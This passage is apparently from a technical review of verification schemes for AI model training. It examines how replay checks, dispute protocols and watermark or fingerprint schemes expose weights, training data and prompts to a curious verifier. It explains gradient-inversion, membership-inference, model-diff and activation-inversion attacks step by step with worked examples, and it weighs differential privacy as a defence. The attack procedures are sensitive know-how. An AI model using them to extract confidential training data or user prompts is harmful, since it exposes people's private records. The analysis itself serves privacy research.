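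Su and colleagues state that their scheme does not keep the data private during disputes. That matters little to a company willing to publish its dataset, but a hospital or bank adapting a model to its own records could not use the scheme as it stands.

The random draw of intervals gives the provider some protection. It combines the posted hashes with public randomness that appears later, so neither side can choose the intervals. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the verifier draws the stages in secret. An honest-but-curious verifier draws them at random, but a malicious one could always ask for the last stage and collect the finished model, and the prover could not prove that the draw was rigged.

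### Opening only the disputed step

Other schemes open nothing unless two parties who did the same training disagree about the result. Srivastava and colleagues have an auditor repeat the entire run. The trainer computes in higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the results, which removes most of the differences between machines. When a value lies close to a rounding boundary, the trainer also records which way it rounded, so the auditor can round the same way. This produced identical weights on three types of GPU for models with 23 million and 117 million parameters.

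Identical weights have identical hashes, so the trainer and the auditor can compare hashes to find where their runs first differ, without showing anyone the weights. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the first segment where the hashes differ, so it sees very little. But the auditor needs the data, the settings and the random seeds to repeat the run, and doing so gives it an exact copy of the model.

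Arun and colleagues let a client give one job to two or more trainers, and the client gets the right answer if at least one is honest. If the results differ, each trainer sends a referee the hashes of, for example, 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the trainers rerun the interval that ends there and send 20 more hashes from it. Three rounds are enough to find one disputed step among 8,000.

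The trainers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation within that step. If they disagree about the structure of the model or about an input, the referee can settle the dispute with hashes alone. If they disagree about an output, they send the inputs themselves and the referee repeats that single operation. This typically takes dozens of megabytes of memory, while one checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes 32 gigabytes at the scheme's precision.

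The referee already knows the starting weights and the training data, though, and every trainer has all the weights and data too. The scheme therefore suits a client who doesn't mind sharing a job with several providers, but not a developer who wants to convince a regulator without showing its data to a competitor. Exact repetition also made training a model with a billion weights 67% slower on one GPU, and the 2025 version does not cover training spread over several GPUs, which large models need.

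*TAO* (2025) handles disputes over neural networks without requiring exact repetition. The challenger reruns slices of the model and compares its outputs with the other party's, number by number, to find the slice that exceeds the expected error. Hashes can't show how far apart two numbers are, so the challenger has to receive the intermediate values themselves. With exact repetition, the parties could compare hashes instead, so it helps protect confidentiality as well as catch forgeries.

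A check of one answer from a finished model can also reveal much less than a whole checkpoint. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the prover commits to all the activations, and the verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking one neuron per layer. If every layer has 1,000 neurons connected to all 1,000 in the layer before, each check uses 1,000 of that layer's million weights. Anchuri and colleagues point out that their protocol is not zero-knowledge, since it reveals these values. Its main guarantee is also narrower, because it is designed to detect when the prover used a substantially different model.

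### What each scheme hands over

The prover rarely sends gradients, but the verifier has to compute them to replay a step. A verifier that replays a segment of 100 steps therefore obtains 100 gradients and every intermediate set of weights, in addition to the checkpoints at either end of the segment.

| Scheme | Weights that reach the verifier | Data and settings | Gradients | All or a sample | Public record |
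|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff | Both ends of each opened segment | Settings; examples from opened segments | Those of opened segments | Sample | None needed; signed root hash |
| Jia and colleagues | Every checkpoint | Settings and batch lists; the whole dataset, or only replayed examples if it is private | Those of replayed segments | All weights; sample of private data | Encrypted for the verifier |
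| Choi and colleagues | Every checkpoint | All data, code and settings | Those of replayed segments | All | None |
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Hashes; real weights stay in the shared cluster | Hashes; real data stay in the cluster | Stay in the cluster | Hashes of the whole record | None needed |
| Zhao and colleagues | Both ends of each sampled stage | All, as part of the assigned task | Those of sampled stages | Sample of weights | Hashes of the weights |
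| Su and colleagues | Trained weights and optimizer state at both ends of each sampled interval | All | Those of sampled intervals, plus two for each comparison | Sample of weights | Data and settings; hashes of checkpoints |
| Srivastava and colleagues (auditor) | All, by retraining | All | All | All | None needed |
| Arun and colleagues (referee) | Starting weights; any among the inputs of one disputed operation | All | Only if the disputed operation uses them | One operation, if there is a dispute | None needed |

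Each sample in the table comes from a single audit. If ten verifiers each open 20 random segments of the same 1,000 and pool the results, they can expect to have 18% of the batches and about a third of all the checkpoints. A prover that expects several audits can avoid this by using one public random draw for all of them, so that every verifier sees the same 20 segments. The later audits then reveal nothing new to the verifiers, but they also don't increase the chance of catching a forger.

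## What can a verifier infer from checkpoints and activations?

A replay check can leave the verifier with checkpoints from stretches of training whose data it never saw. For example, if it opens segments 5 and 7 under Berghoff's scheme, it also holds the checkpoints at both ends of segment 6. The training examples in segment 6 caused the difference between those two checkpoints, so a curious verifier can try to infer the examples from the difference.

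### Working back from two checkpoints to one example

In the simplest case, the verifier can recover the data exactly. For example, suppose a linear model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results to a constant called the bias. Its weights and bias start at 0, and it takes one training step, at learning rate 0.1, on a single example with inputs *x* = (3, 1) and target *y* = 2. The loss is ½(prediction − *y*)². The model predicts 0, so its error is −2. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, which gives (−6, −2), and the gradient for the bias is the error itself, −2. Subtracting 0.1 times the gradient gives the next checkpoint, with weights (0.6, 0.2) and bias 0.2.

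A verifier who sees only the two checkpoints can divide the change in the weights by the change in the bias:

(0.6, 0.2) / 0.2 = (3, 1) = *x*.

Dividing the change in the weight by the change in the bias cancels the error, so the verifier doesn't need to know it. The change in the bias then gives the error, since 0.2 = −0.1 × (−2), and because the model predicted 0, the target must have been 2. The verifier needs only two checkpoints and the learning rate, which a replay check supplies. The same division works at any neuron in the first layer of a neural network whose bias changes, as long as the batch contains only one example.

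A larger batch mixes the examples. Suppose the batch also contains the inputs (1, 2) with target 4, for which the error is −4. The step averages the two gradients and moves the model to weights (0.5, 0.5) and bias 0.3. Dividing the weights by the bias now gives (1.67, 1.67), an average of the two examples' inputs in which the second counts twice as much because its error is twice as large. The verifier has three numbers from which to work out six unknowns, the four inputs and two targets.

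Taking several steps between checkpoints has a similar effect, but only if the later steps use new data. If the second step uses the original example again, the model reaches weights (0.54, 0.18) and bias 0.18, and the ratio is still (3, 1). If the second step uses (1, 2) instead, the model reaches weights (0.88, 0.76) and bias 0.48, and the ratio is (1.83, 1.58). This mixture is harder to separate, because the second error depends on intermediate weights that the verifier never saw.

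Adaptive optimizers distort the ratio. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and squared gradients, and uses the second to rescale the first, so weights with large gradients don't move much further than the others. On the first step, this rescaling leaves only the sign of each gradient. In the one-example case, both weights and the bias would move by 0.1, and the ratio would be (1, 1). Any example with positive inputs and a positive target would produce the same checkpoint.

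But a verifier who replays an Adam step also receives these running averages. With the usual setting, the new average of the gradients is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest gradient. The average starts at zero, so after the first step it is (−0.6, −0.2) for the weights and −0.2 for the bias. Multiplying these by ten gives the gradient.

Over a longer interval the average combines many gradients, but the last ten steps make up about 65% of it however long the interval is. The averages saved with a checkpoint therefore mainly reflect the last few batches before it, even if the next checkpoint is 2,000 steps away, as in the scheme by Su and colleagues. A prover with private data would reveal more by sharing these averages than by sharing the weights alone.

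### Why text is easier to recover than numbers

The batch of two examples has too many unknowns because its inputs could be any numbers. Text is more constrained because a language model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker who has the model has all of these embeddings, so it only needs to find out which ones went into the mixture. A layer with many neurons also provides many different mixtures of the same embeddings.

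Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the batch contains two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient at each neuron is a mixture of the two, perhaps (1, 1, 3) at one neuron and (2, −1, 3) at another. In every such mixture, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The attacker can work out this rule from the two gradients and test each embedding in the vocabulary against it. The embedding (1, 0, 2) passes and (1, 1, 1) fails. If the batch had a third, unrelated token, the mixtures could be any three numbers, and every candidate would pass. The test therefore works only if the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2).

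Researchers developed such attacks for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by sending gradients instead of data to a central server. They usually assume that the server is honest but curious, so their results also apply to a verifier that sees the same information. DAGER, an earlier attack, applies the test above to every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. Three papers from 2026 go beyond DAGER.

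*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the test only to shortlist tokens. It ranks tokens by how nearly they satisfy the rule in several parts of a layer, combines the best ones into candidate sentences, and computes the gradient each sentence would have produced. It then picks the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. Omitting this last step hurt the results more than any other omission. For 16 film reviews mixed into one gradient, the attack scored 76 out of 100 on a measure sensitive to word order, while DAGER scored 32. With the small GPT-2, such a batch took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, so the computing time would not deter a curious verifier.

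A test that tokens either pass or fail breaks down when rounding shifts the gradients slightly. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) start from an arbitrary embedding, adjust it until it comes as close as possible to passing, and then take the nearest real token. When they stored the gradients in a format that keeps only two to three significant digits, TIGER's score fell from 99 to 94.5, while DAGER recovered nothing. The attack works best on models that process text from left to right, because it can settle each token before moving to the next. In models that process the whole text at once, it has to find all the tokens together.

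*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) presents an attack on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a number called the rank, typically between 1 and 64. Their gradients contain so few mixtures that DAGER needs a batch with no more tokens than the rank. *MineGrad* gets around this limit by poisoning the starting model, choosing its weights so that each column of the gradient is dominated by the embedding at one chosen position.

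| Attack | Model | Batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | GPT-J-6B | 1 review of up to 512 tokens | Score of 99.5 |
| | | 8 reviews | 88.4 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-IT | 1 text of 16 tokens | 98.8 |
| | | 8 texts of 16 tokens | 92.2 |
| | EmbeddingGemma-300M (reads whole text at once) | 16 texts of 16 tokens | 60.3 |
| Sami and colleagues | RoBERTa-base with LoRA, rank 4 | 1 text of 16 tokens | Nearly everything |
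| | | 64 texts | 42–52% of tokens |

The scores in the table measure how many words or tokens the attacker got right, in any order, with 100 as the maximum.

A verifier that follows the rules of a replay check could not carry out the attack on LoRA, because it doesn't choose the prover's starting model. A regulator that supplied an approved starting model for companies to adapt could carry it out, but only by breaking the rules. The other two attacks don't require tampering with the model. They need the model's weights and the gradient of one batch, and Kalikman and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how many texts the batch contains and how long they are. A replay verifier has the weights and usually the settings. It computes the gradients for the segments it replays, but it already has the data that an attack would recover. For the other segments, it has only the difference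 between two checkpoints.

### When the gap is as good as a gradient

With plain gradient descent and one step between checkpoints, the difference between consecutive checkpoints is the gradient times the learning rate, with the sign reversed. With more steps, it is a sum of these scaled gradients, each computed at slightly different weights.

Li and Li tested such a sum on GPT-2. A participant trained on its own data for 2 to 20 epochs and sent only the total change in its weights. The attack still scored between 93 and almost 100. It did best at the lowest learning rate, where the weights move least and the steps are most alike. This is good evidence that taking several steps does not protect a small dataset, although the extra epochs repeated the same text, as the second step on (3, 1) did in the linear model.

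A large training run uses new text at every step. If each batch has 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the change between consecutive checkpoints mixes 100 million tokens, while each embedding has only a few thousand numbers. The mixtures then fill the whole embedding space, so the token test can't rule out any token. Kalikman and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, whose signal fades as the number of tokens approaches the length of an embedding. These experiments give no evidence that a verifier could read the text of a large training run from its checkpoints in this way.

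A verifier may be able to infer more about the training data when a model is adapted to a few hundred confidential documents, because the batches may be small and the prover may save checkpoints often. Fang and colleagues wanted shorter intervals between checkpoints to stop forgers, but shorter intervals also bring the difference between consecutive checkpoints closer to a single gradient. If the run uses Adam, the optimizer's running averages supply some of the gradient information missing from that difference.

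Rounding checkpoints can hide small weight changes from the verifier. A checkpoint that keeps three significant digits records a weight of 0.6002 as 0.600, so a change from 0.6000 to 0.6002 disappears. Late in training, when steps are small, a verifier who subtracts one coarsely rounded checkpoint from another may lose much of the update. But the prover can't round too coarsely, because the verifier has to restart training from the same checkpoint.

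### Comparing snapshots that are further apart

A verifier with two distant checkpoints can look at how the model's behavior changed instead of trying to reconstruct batches. An early study of this idea, *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020), compared the probabilities that two snapshots give to each next word. Suppose that after "Turkey" both snapshots give "is" a probability of 0.2, while the probability of "searched" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The newer model still ranks "is" far above "searched", but ranking words by relative increase puts "searched" first, because its probability grew a hundredfold. Repeating this word by word builds up whole phrases.

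Researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 more tokens from a newsgroup about the Middle East. A search comparing the two models, starting from "Turkey", returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. The same search on the updated model alone did not return it among the first 10,000 results.

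This attack needs only query access to both models, and a replay verifier has the models themselves. However, the model tested was tiny by current standards, and the added messages differed sharply from the rest of the data. Between two checkpoints of a large run, every batch counts as added data, so only phrases that the model memorized during that interval would stand out.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also point out that comparing models can expose data that a company has removed. If someone asks a company to delete their messages and it retrains without them, the difference between the old and new models can reveal those messages. A verifier checking that the company retrained without the messages would normally hold both models.

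The effect also occurs with tables of records. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, changed one entry in one person's record, retrained the model from scratch and tried to guess the new value. They chose the possible value for which the model's confidence in the correct answer had risen most after retraining. When a census record changed from married to divorced, one of five possible values, they guessed correctly 32% of the time with both models and 12% with only the new one. Using both models was more accurate in 17 of the 18 kinds of change they tested.

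Rare values leaked most. In a set of loan records, an attacker could guess a move from California to New York 6% of the time, but a move from California to South Dakota 65% of the time. The attacker has to know the rest of the record and that it has changed, so the danger is limited to verifiers who already know a lot about the people in the data.

A competitor can also use two snapshots to learn what kind of data to use. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker has a model's original and fine-tuned weights but none of the fine-tuning data. The attacker collects public text, labels it with the fine-tuned model, and computes how training on each passage would have changed the original weights. The attacker then selects passages whose combined effect would move the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

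In the linear model, the two weights and the bias changed by (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the true example pushes them in the direction (6, 2, 2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 4.4. A candidate with inputs (1, 3) and target 1 pushes in the direction (1, 3, 1) and scores only 1.4. But a candidate with inputs (6, 2) and target 1 scores 4.2, so the method would select it even though the model never trained on it.

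For their main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to sort AG News articles into four topics. They then trained a new model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages they had selected. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and an expert benchmark of 88%. On film reviews, the same method raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, against a benchmark of 81%.

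The selected passages were useful substitutes for the original data but not much closer to it in content. On the news task, their vocabulary overlap with the real data rose only from 82% to 85%. The fine-tuning had used Adam and made three passes over 10,000 examples, which would prevent exact reconstruction, but the overall direction of the long update was still informative. The researchers also had to interpolate intermediate checkpoints linearly between the two models. A replay verifier may hold the real ones, which should make the search easier. For a developer whose main secret is how it chooses data, a verifier finding useful substitutes may be a more realistic risk than one recovering the text itself.

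### Was this document in the training data?

A verifier may want to know whether the prover trained on a particular document, such as a copyrighted book or a patient's file. Plain hashes let it look for an exact copy, but membership inference is useful when the hashes are hidden or the verifier's copy differs slightly from the prover's.

The simplest test flags documents on which the model has a low loss, but some documents are easy for any model to predict. The strongest tests therefore train many comparison models without the document in question, which takes too much compute when the model is large. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) avoids the extra training by looking at similar examples from outside the training set, called neighbors. If the model is much more confident about an example than about its neighbors, it probably trained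 on the example.

A model that has memorized an example also becomes more confident about very similar examples, or neighbors, which makes the difference in confidence harder to see. Rita and colleagues therefore measure confidence on the neighbors with an early checkpoint, saved before the model has memorized much, and confidence on the example itself with the finished model. For image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset, with neighbors taken from its test images, this raised the share of training examples detected from 74.9% to 99.0%. The test was set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 examples that were not in the training data.

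Those figures come from conditions that favor the attacks. The researchers deliberately mislabeled the examples they tested, which makes a model memorize them more strongly, and the classifiers were small. On CIFAR-100, an older and simpler test found 99% of the training examples without neighbors or checkpoints. On the easier CIFAR-10, the older test found 23%, the best method with an early checkpoint found 85%, and an attack that trained many comparison models found 97%. The same rates may not hold for language models.

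Even an excellent test for whether a document was in the training data produces many false positives when the verifier runs it on a large set of candidates. Suppose that 1,000 of a million candidate documents were in the training data. A test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 990 documents correctly and 999 wrongly. Such a test is much better at confirming a suspicion about one document than at listing the contents of a dataset.

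Rita and colleagues think an early checkpoint suits internal audits because outside attackers rarely have one, but a replay check gives one to an outside verifier. The verifier may have a further advantage because it knows the batches it replayed were in the training data, and it can use them to find the checkpoint and threshold that work best.

A verifier with the full series of checkpoints might even be able to tell when a document appeared in training. It could take the memorization test that Choi and colleagues designed for declared data and run it on any document it owns.

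### From activations back to the prompt

Some schemes for checking a model's answers, such as the one by Anchuri and colleagues, reveal activations to the verifier. These are long lists of numbers that look nothing like the prompt.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the activations at a prompt's last token determine the whole prompt. Their theorem covers transformers that read from left to right, the design behind most current language models. It assumes that the model starts from random weights and is trained for a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps, with a learning rate between 0 and 1. With probability 1, any two different prompts then produce different activations at their last token.

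The proof depends on how rarely smooth functions coincide. If a model had a single weight *w*, and one prompt produced the activation *w*² and another produced *w* + 2, the two would be equal only at *w* = 2 and *w* = −1. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either value. In a transformer with billions of weights, the weights that give two prompts equal activations also form an infinitely thin set, unless the activations are equal for all weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that exception by constructing weights for which the activations differ. They also show that a training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but can't squeeze a region of it into such a thin set.

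The theorem assumes exact numbers and smooth functions, and someone could deliberately defeat it by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also round numbers, so in practice the activations have to differ by a measurable amount. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models and found no two with the same activations. The smallest differences were far larger than 0.000001, the threshold for counting a pair as a match.

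An algorithm called SIPIT recovers a prompt from left to right. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. In a toy model with three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, worth 1, 2 and 3, each activation is half the previous one plus the value of the current token. If the attacker sees the activations 2 and 2, the first token must be *b*. The attacker then adds each token's value to half of the first activation, which gives 2, 3 or 4, so the second token is *a* and the prompt is *ba*.

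Finding the tokens one at a time takes at most three trials per position, so the work grows linearly with prompt length, rather than exponentially as it would in a search through whole prompts. The method also tolerates small errors. In the toy model the candidates are 1 apart, so any error below 0.5 still leads to the right token.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, it took about nine minutes per prompt and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

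Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a less direct search. It adjusts an arbitrary embedding until the model produces the observed activation, then looks for the nearest real token. On GPT-2 small, with 10-token prompts from ordinary web pages, this search recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and a wider choice of candidates at the end. Most of the remaining mistakes involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was 27 to 47 times faster.

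With the slower method, an attacker can tell whether it has recovered the right text without seeing the original. A wrong token leaves a mismatch with the observed activations, and the mismatch grows with every later token. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger for a failed recovery than for a successful one.

Whether a rule-following verifier could do any of this depends on what data it receives for the check. In many checks of a model's answers, the verifier receives the prompt, reruns the model and compares the results, so it needs no attack to learn the prompt. A customer who checks the answer to its own question also already knows the prompt.

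The attack matters if the verifier gets the activations but not the prompt, for instance when an auditor checks a provider's answers to other people's questions. The verifier also needs the weights to run the search. It has them if the model is public, but if the model is secret, a check like that of Anchuri and colleagues reveals far too few of them.

If a verifier receives only the activations at the last token, the theorem implies that they belong to a single prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of finding it to future work. The verifier could still test a suspected prompt by running the model on it and comparing the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits full activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same data-protection duties. On that view, an auditor who deletes the prompts after a check but keeps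 the full activations is still handling the user's text.

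## How far do noise, fingerprints and secure hardware limit the leak?

A verifier that holds two checkpoints, or a full set of activations, can infer a lot about the data used to produce them. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this but would take a great deal of computation. Designers of checks that need less computation add noise to what the verifier receives, send it a short fingerprint instead, or have a secure chip inspect the secrets in the verifier's place.

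### Noise that masks one example

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change what an observer sees. Two datasets are neighbors if one contains a single example that the other lacks. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors *D* and *D*′ and every set *E* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

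ε limits how far apart the two probabilities may be, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's file was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, nothing it sees can raise that above e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), which is 73% for ε = 1 but 99.97% for ε = 8.

The usual way to train with this guarantee is a method called DP-SGD. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, write one step of it as

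θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = θ<sub>*t*</sub> − (η / |*B*<sub>*t*</sub>|) · (Σ clip(*g*<sub>*x*</sub>, *C*) + *Z*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> are the weights, η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the examples *x* in the batch *B*<sub>*t*</sub>. Clipping shrinks any gradient *g*<sub>*x*</sub> longer than *C* to length *C*. The noise *Z*<sub>*t*</sub> is a random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*.

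A verifier could use two checkpoints to recover the linear model's single training example, which had inputs (3, 1). The gradient was (−6, −2) for the weights and −2 for the bias, with a total length of 6.6. Clipping with *C* = 1 shrinks it to (−0.90, −0.30, −0.30), but dividing the first two numbers by the third still gives (3, 1). If the added noise is (0.4, −0.7, 0.9), the gradient becomes (−0.50, −1.00, 0.60), and the same division gives (−0.8, −1.7), which has little to do with the example.

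Clipping is still necessary because it limits how much one example can change the model, which determines how much noise is needed to hide that change. The noise goes into the sum over the whole batch, so it disturbs the average less when the batch is large.

Each training step loses some privacy, and the standard analysis adds up the loss over the whole run. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting bound holds even if the observer's test depends on every intermediate model. A replay verifier therefore can't push the privacy loss above the stated ε by comparing 40 checkpoints.

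Cebere and colleagues note that part of the usual guarantee depends on the observer not knowing which examples went into which batch. A replay check often gives the verifier the batch lists, so the prover has to calculate a weaker guarantee against that verifier. The guarantee also covers only single examples. If 50 records describe the same patient, the bound on what the verifier learns about that patient can be as high as 50ε. The guarantee doesn't protect the weights themselves, since the verifier can still copy the model and run it.

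Noise also makes models less accurate. Modi and colleagues cite a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With ε of about 1, the best classifier was 60% accurate, compared with more than 99% without privacy. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8, and e<sup>8</sup> is roughly 3,000.

### Does it help to hide the intermediate models?

For convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, showing the verifier only the finished model provably gives the prover a better privacy guarantee, because later noisy steps gradually cover up the examples used early on. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex.

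Cebere and colleagues tested whether hiding the intermediate models protects privacy against a worst-case attacker. The attacker chooses in advance the gradient that an example will contribute at each step, rather than planting an unusual example, and then tries to tell from the final model whether the example was there. When the attacker put the largest allowed gradient on a single weight at every step, its success matched the theoretical limit for an observer who sees every intermediate model, so hiding those models gave no extra protection in this case.

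To see why, suppose the example pushes one weight by 1 in each of 100 steps, the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 10, and nothing else moves that weight. After 100 steps, the pushes add up to 100, and the total noise has a standard deviation of √100 × 10 = 100. Someone who saw every step could do no better than someone who saw only the final weight, because the best test would just add up the steps.

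The result was less clear when the crafted gradient was missing from some steps. If the batch was large compared with the noise, an attacker who could also design the loss function still reached the limit. With small batches, Cebere and colleagues found strong evidence that hiding the models helps, though less than in the convex case.

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) ruled out a general benefit from hiding the intermediate models by constructing a loss function that carries the evidence from each one into the next. With this loss, the final model leaks exactly as much as all the intermediate models together. Nobody would train a real model with it, but a benefit that held for every loss function would have to hold for this one too.

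Modi and colleagues report that by 2026, attacks in a broad range of settings had come within about 30% of the proven ε, including some in which the attacker saw only the final model. They propose dropping outlying examples during training, using a score that depends on the rest of the data only through the privately trained model. This brought the leakage that standard attacks could detect close to zero with little loss of accuracy, but it did not change the proven ε. They caution that the measured figure does not guarantee protection against future attacks, and it comes mainly from tests in which the attacker sees only the final model. A trainer can ensure this by not publishing checkpoints, but a replay check requires giving them to the verifier.

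### The seed that removes the noise

Noise makes a training step harder to check by replay, because a verifier who repeats the step without knowing the noise will not get the recorded result. Clipping limits the part of the update that comes from the data to a length of η*C*, while the noise has a typical length of ησ*C*√*d* / |*B*| for a model with *d* weights. With a billion weights, a batch of 1,000 and σ = 1, the noise is about 32 times as long as the largest possible update from the data. A tolerance wide enough to accept an honest prover's step would therefore also accept a step computed on any other data.

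The prover can instead give the verifier the seed, the short number a computer uses to generate its random draws. The verifier can then reproduce the step exactly, but it can also subtract the noise. In the linear model, subtracting (0.4, −0.7, 0.9) from (−0.50, −1.00, 0.60) leaves (−0.90, −0.30, −0.30), and the division again gives (3, 1).

Revealing the noise seed for a segment that the verifier replays gives away little, because the verifier already has that segment's examples. But if a single seed generates the noise for the whole run, examples the verifier never saw lose their protection too. A verifier that opens segments 5 and 7 holds the checkpoints on either side of segment 6, so it can use the seed to generate all the noise of segment 6 and subtract the total from the difference between the checkpoints. This could easily happen with *Training Witnesses*, which counts random seeds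 as part of the training state or the data in its formal description and gives the verifier the complete initial state. If the noise seed is in that state, the verifier can regenerate the noise for every step.

A prover can limit the leak by using an independent seed for each segment, committing to all the seeds at the start and opening only those the verifier selects. The examples in the opened segments are still exposed.

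A prover that picks its own seeds could also try many and keep the one whose noise harms the model least. Commitments can prevent this. The prover commits to a secret number, say 7, the verifier replies with a random number, say 6, and the seed is their sum modulo 11, which is 2. The prover can't control the seed, and the verifier doesn't know it. The verifier still needs confirmation that the training used the noise from this seed, which a zero-knowledge proof, as in Confidential-DPproof, or a secure enclave can provide without revealing the seed.

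### Watermarks instead of replay

PoLO, the scheme by Deng and colleagues, avoids the seed problem by not replaying anything. They explicitly assume an honest-but-curious verifier that tries to learn the private training data.

The prover divides training into stretches called shards. During each shard, it embeds a string of bits, called a watermark, in the weights. At the start of a shard, it hashes the previous checkpoint together with the shard's number, its own identity and a secret number from the verifier. The hash determines the watermark, a key for reading it and the positions of the weights that will carry it. An extra term in the loss then pulls those weights toward the watermark until 99% of the bits can be read from them. The prover then adds noise to a random selection of the other weights and saves the result as the shard's checkpoint.

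To check a shard, the verifier receives its checkpoint and the one before it. It recomputes the hash, reads the watermark bits, and accepts if at least 70% of them match and the model scores well enough on a public test set. An unrelated model would match about half the bits by chance. Changing one checkpoint changes the hash, which invalidates the later watermarks.

This is much faster than replay. Checking the whole run took 342 seconds for VGG16, an image classifier, compared with 24,693 seconds for replay. For a fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, checking took less than a minute, compared with 77 minutes for replay.

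PoLO's verifier never sees the training data, but a valid chain of watermarks is evidence only that someone did the work of producing these models in order. It doesn't show whether the models were trained on licensed or stolen books, so PoLO can't replace a replay check when the claim is about the data.

Deng and colleagues tested the noise against one attack. The attacker knows the model's design and training method and has a public dataset similar to the private one. It trains its own models on the public images, then trains a decoder to reconstruct training images from a model's weights and outputs. Deng and colleagues applied the decoder to a PoLO checkpoint and measured how similar the reconstructed images were to the private ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

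| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The noise clearly weakens this attack, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate the model remains at each noise level. The attacker also works from one checkpoint, while a PoLO verifier gets at least two and can compare them. Other attacks, such as membership inference, might be less affected by the noise.

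The default noise carries no formal guarantee. Nothing limits how far one example can move the weights, and some weights receive no noise. Deng and colleagues offer an optional variant with a proof, in which the prover shortens the total change to the weights over a shard to a length of at most *G*. It then adds noise with standard deviation

σ ≥ 2*G* · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to 9.7*G*. The noise on each weight would be almost ten times as large as the permitted change to all the weights combined, which would probably ruin the model. DP-SGD needs far less noise because it clips each example's gradient separately, so one example in a batch of 1,000 can move the average by at most a thousandth of *C*. When the whole shard is clipped at once, one example could have caused the entire change. Each shard also uses its own ε, and the runs in one set of PoLO tests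 had between 44 and 95 shards. Deng and colleagues report no experiments with this variant.

The weights remain readable in either version. The verifier rejects any checkpoint whose accuracy is too low, so the noise can never be strong enough to make the model useless to the verifier. Verification also starts from the last shard and works backward, so the verifier receives the finished model first. That is harmless on the model marketplaces PoLO is meant for if the verifier is the buyer, but PoLO doesn't help a developer who wants to keep its weights from a regulator.

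A PoLO verifier also learns where the watermark is, because it recomputes the positions. Deng and colleagues tested forgers who didn't know these positions. They concede that someone with the final key and positions could at most forge ownership of the final checkpoint, not of the earlier shards.

### Fingerprints of weights and text

The prover can also keep its checkpoints and publish a fingerprint of each. In *Training Witnesses*, a program running alongside the training multiplies every weight matrix by a few fixed directions and hashes the result. Suppose a tiny matrix has weights (0.6, 0.2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52. If a cheating trainer changes only the first weight to 0.7, the projection becomes 0.58 and the hash no longer matches.

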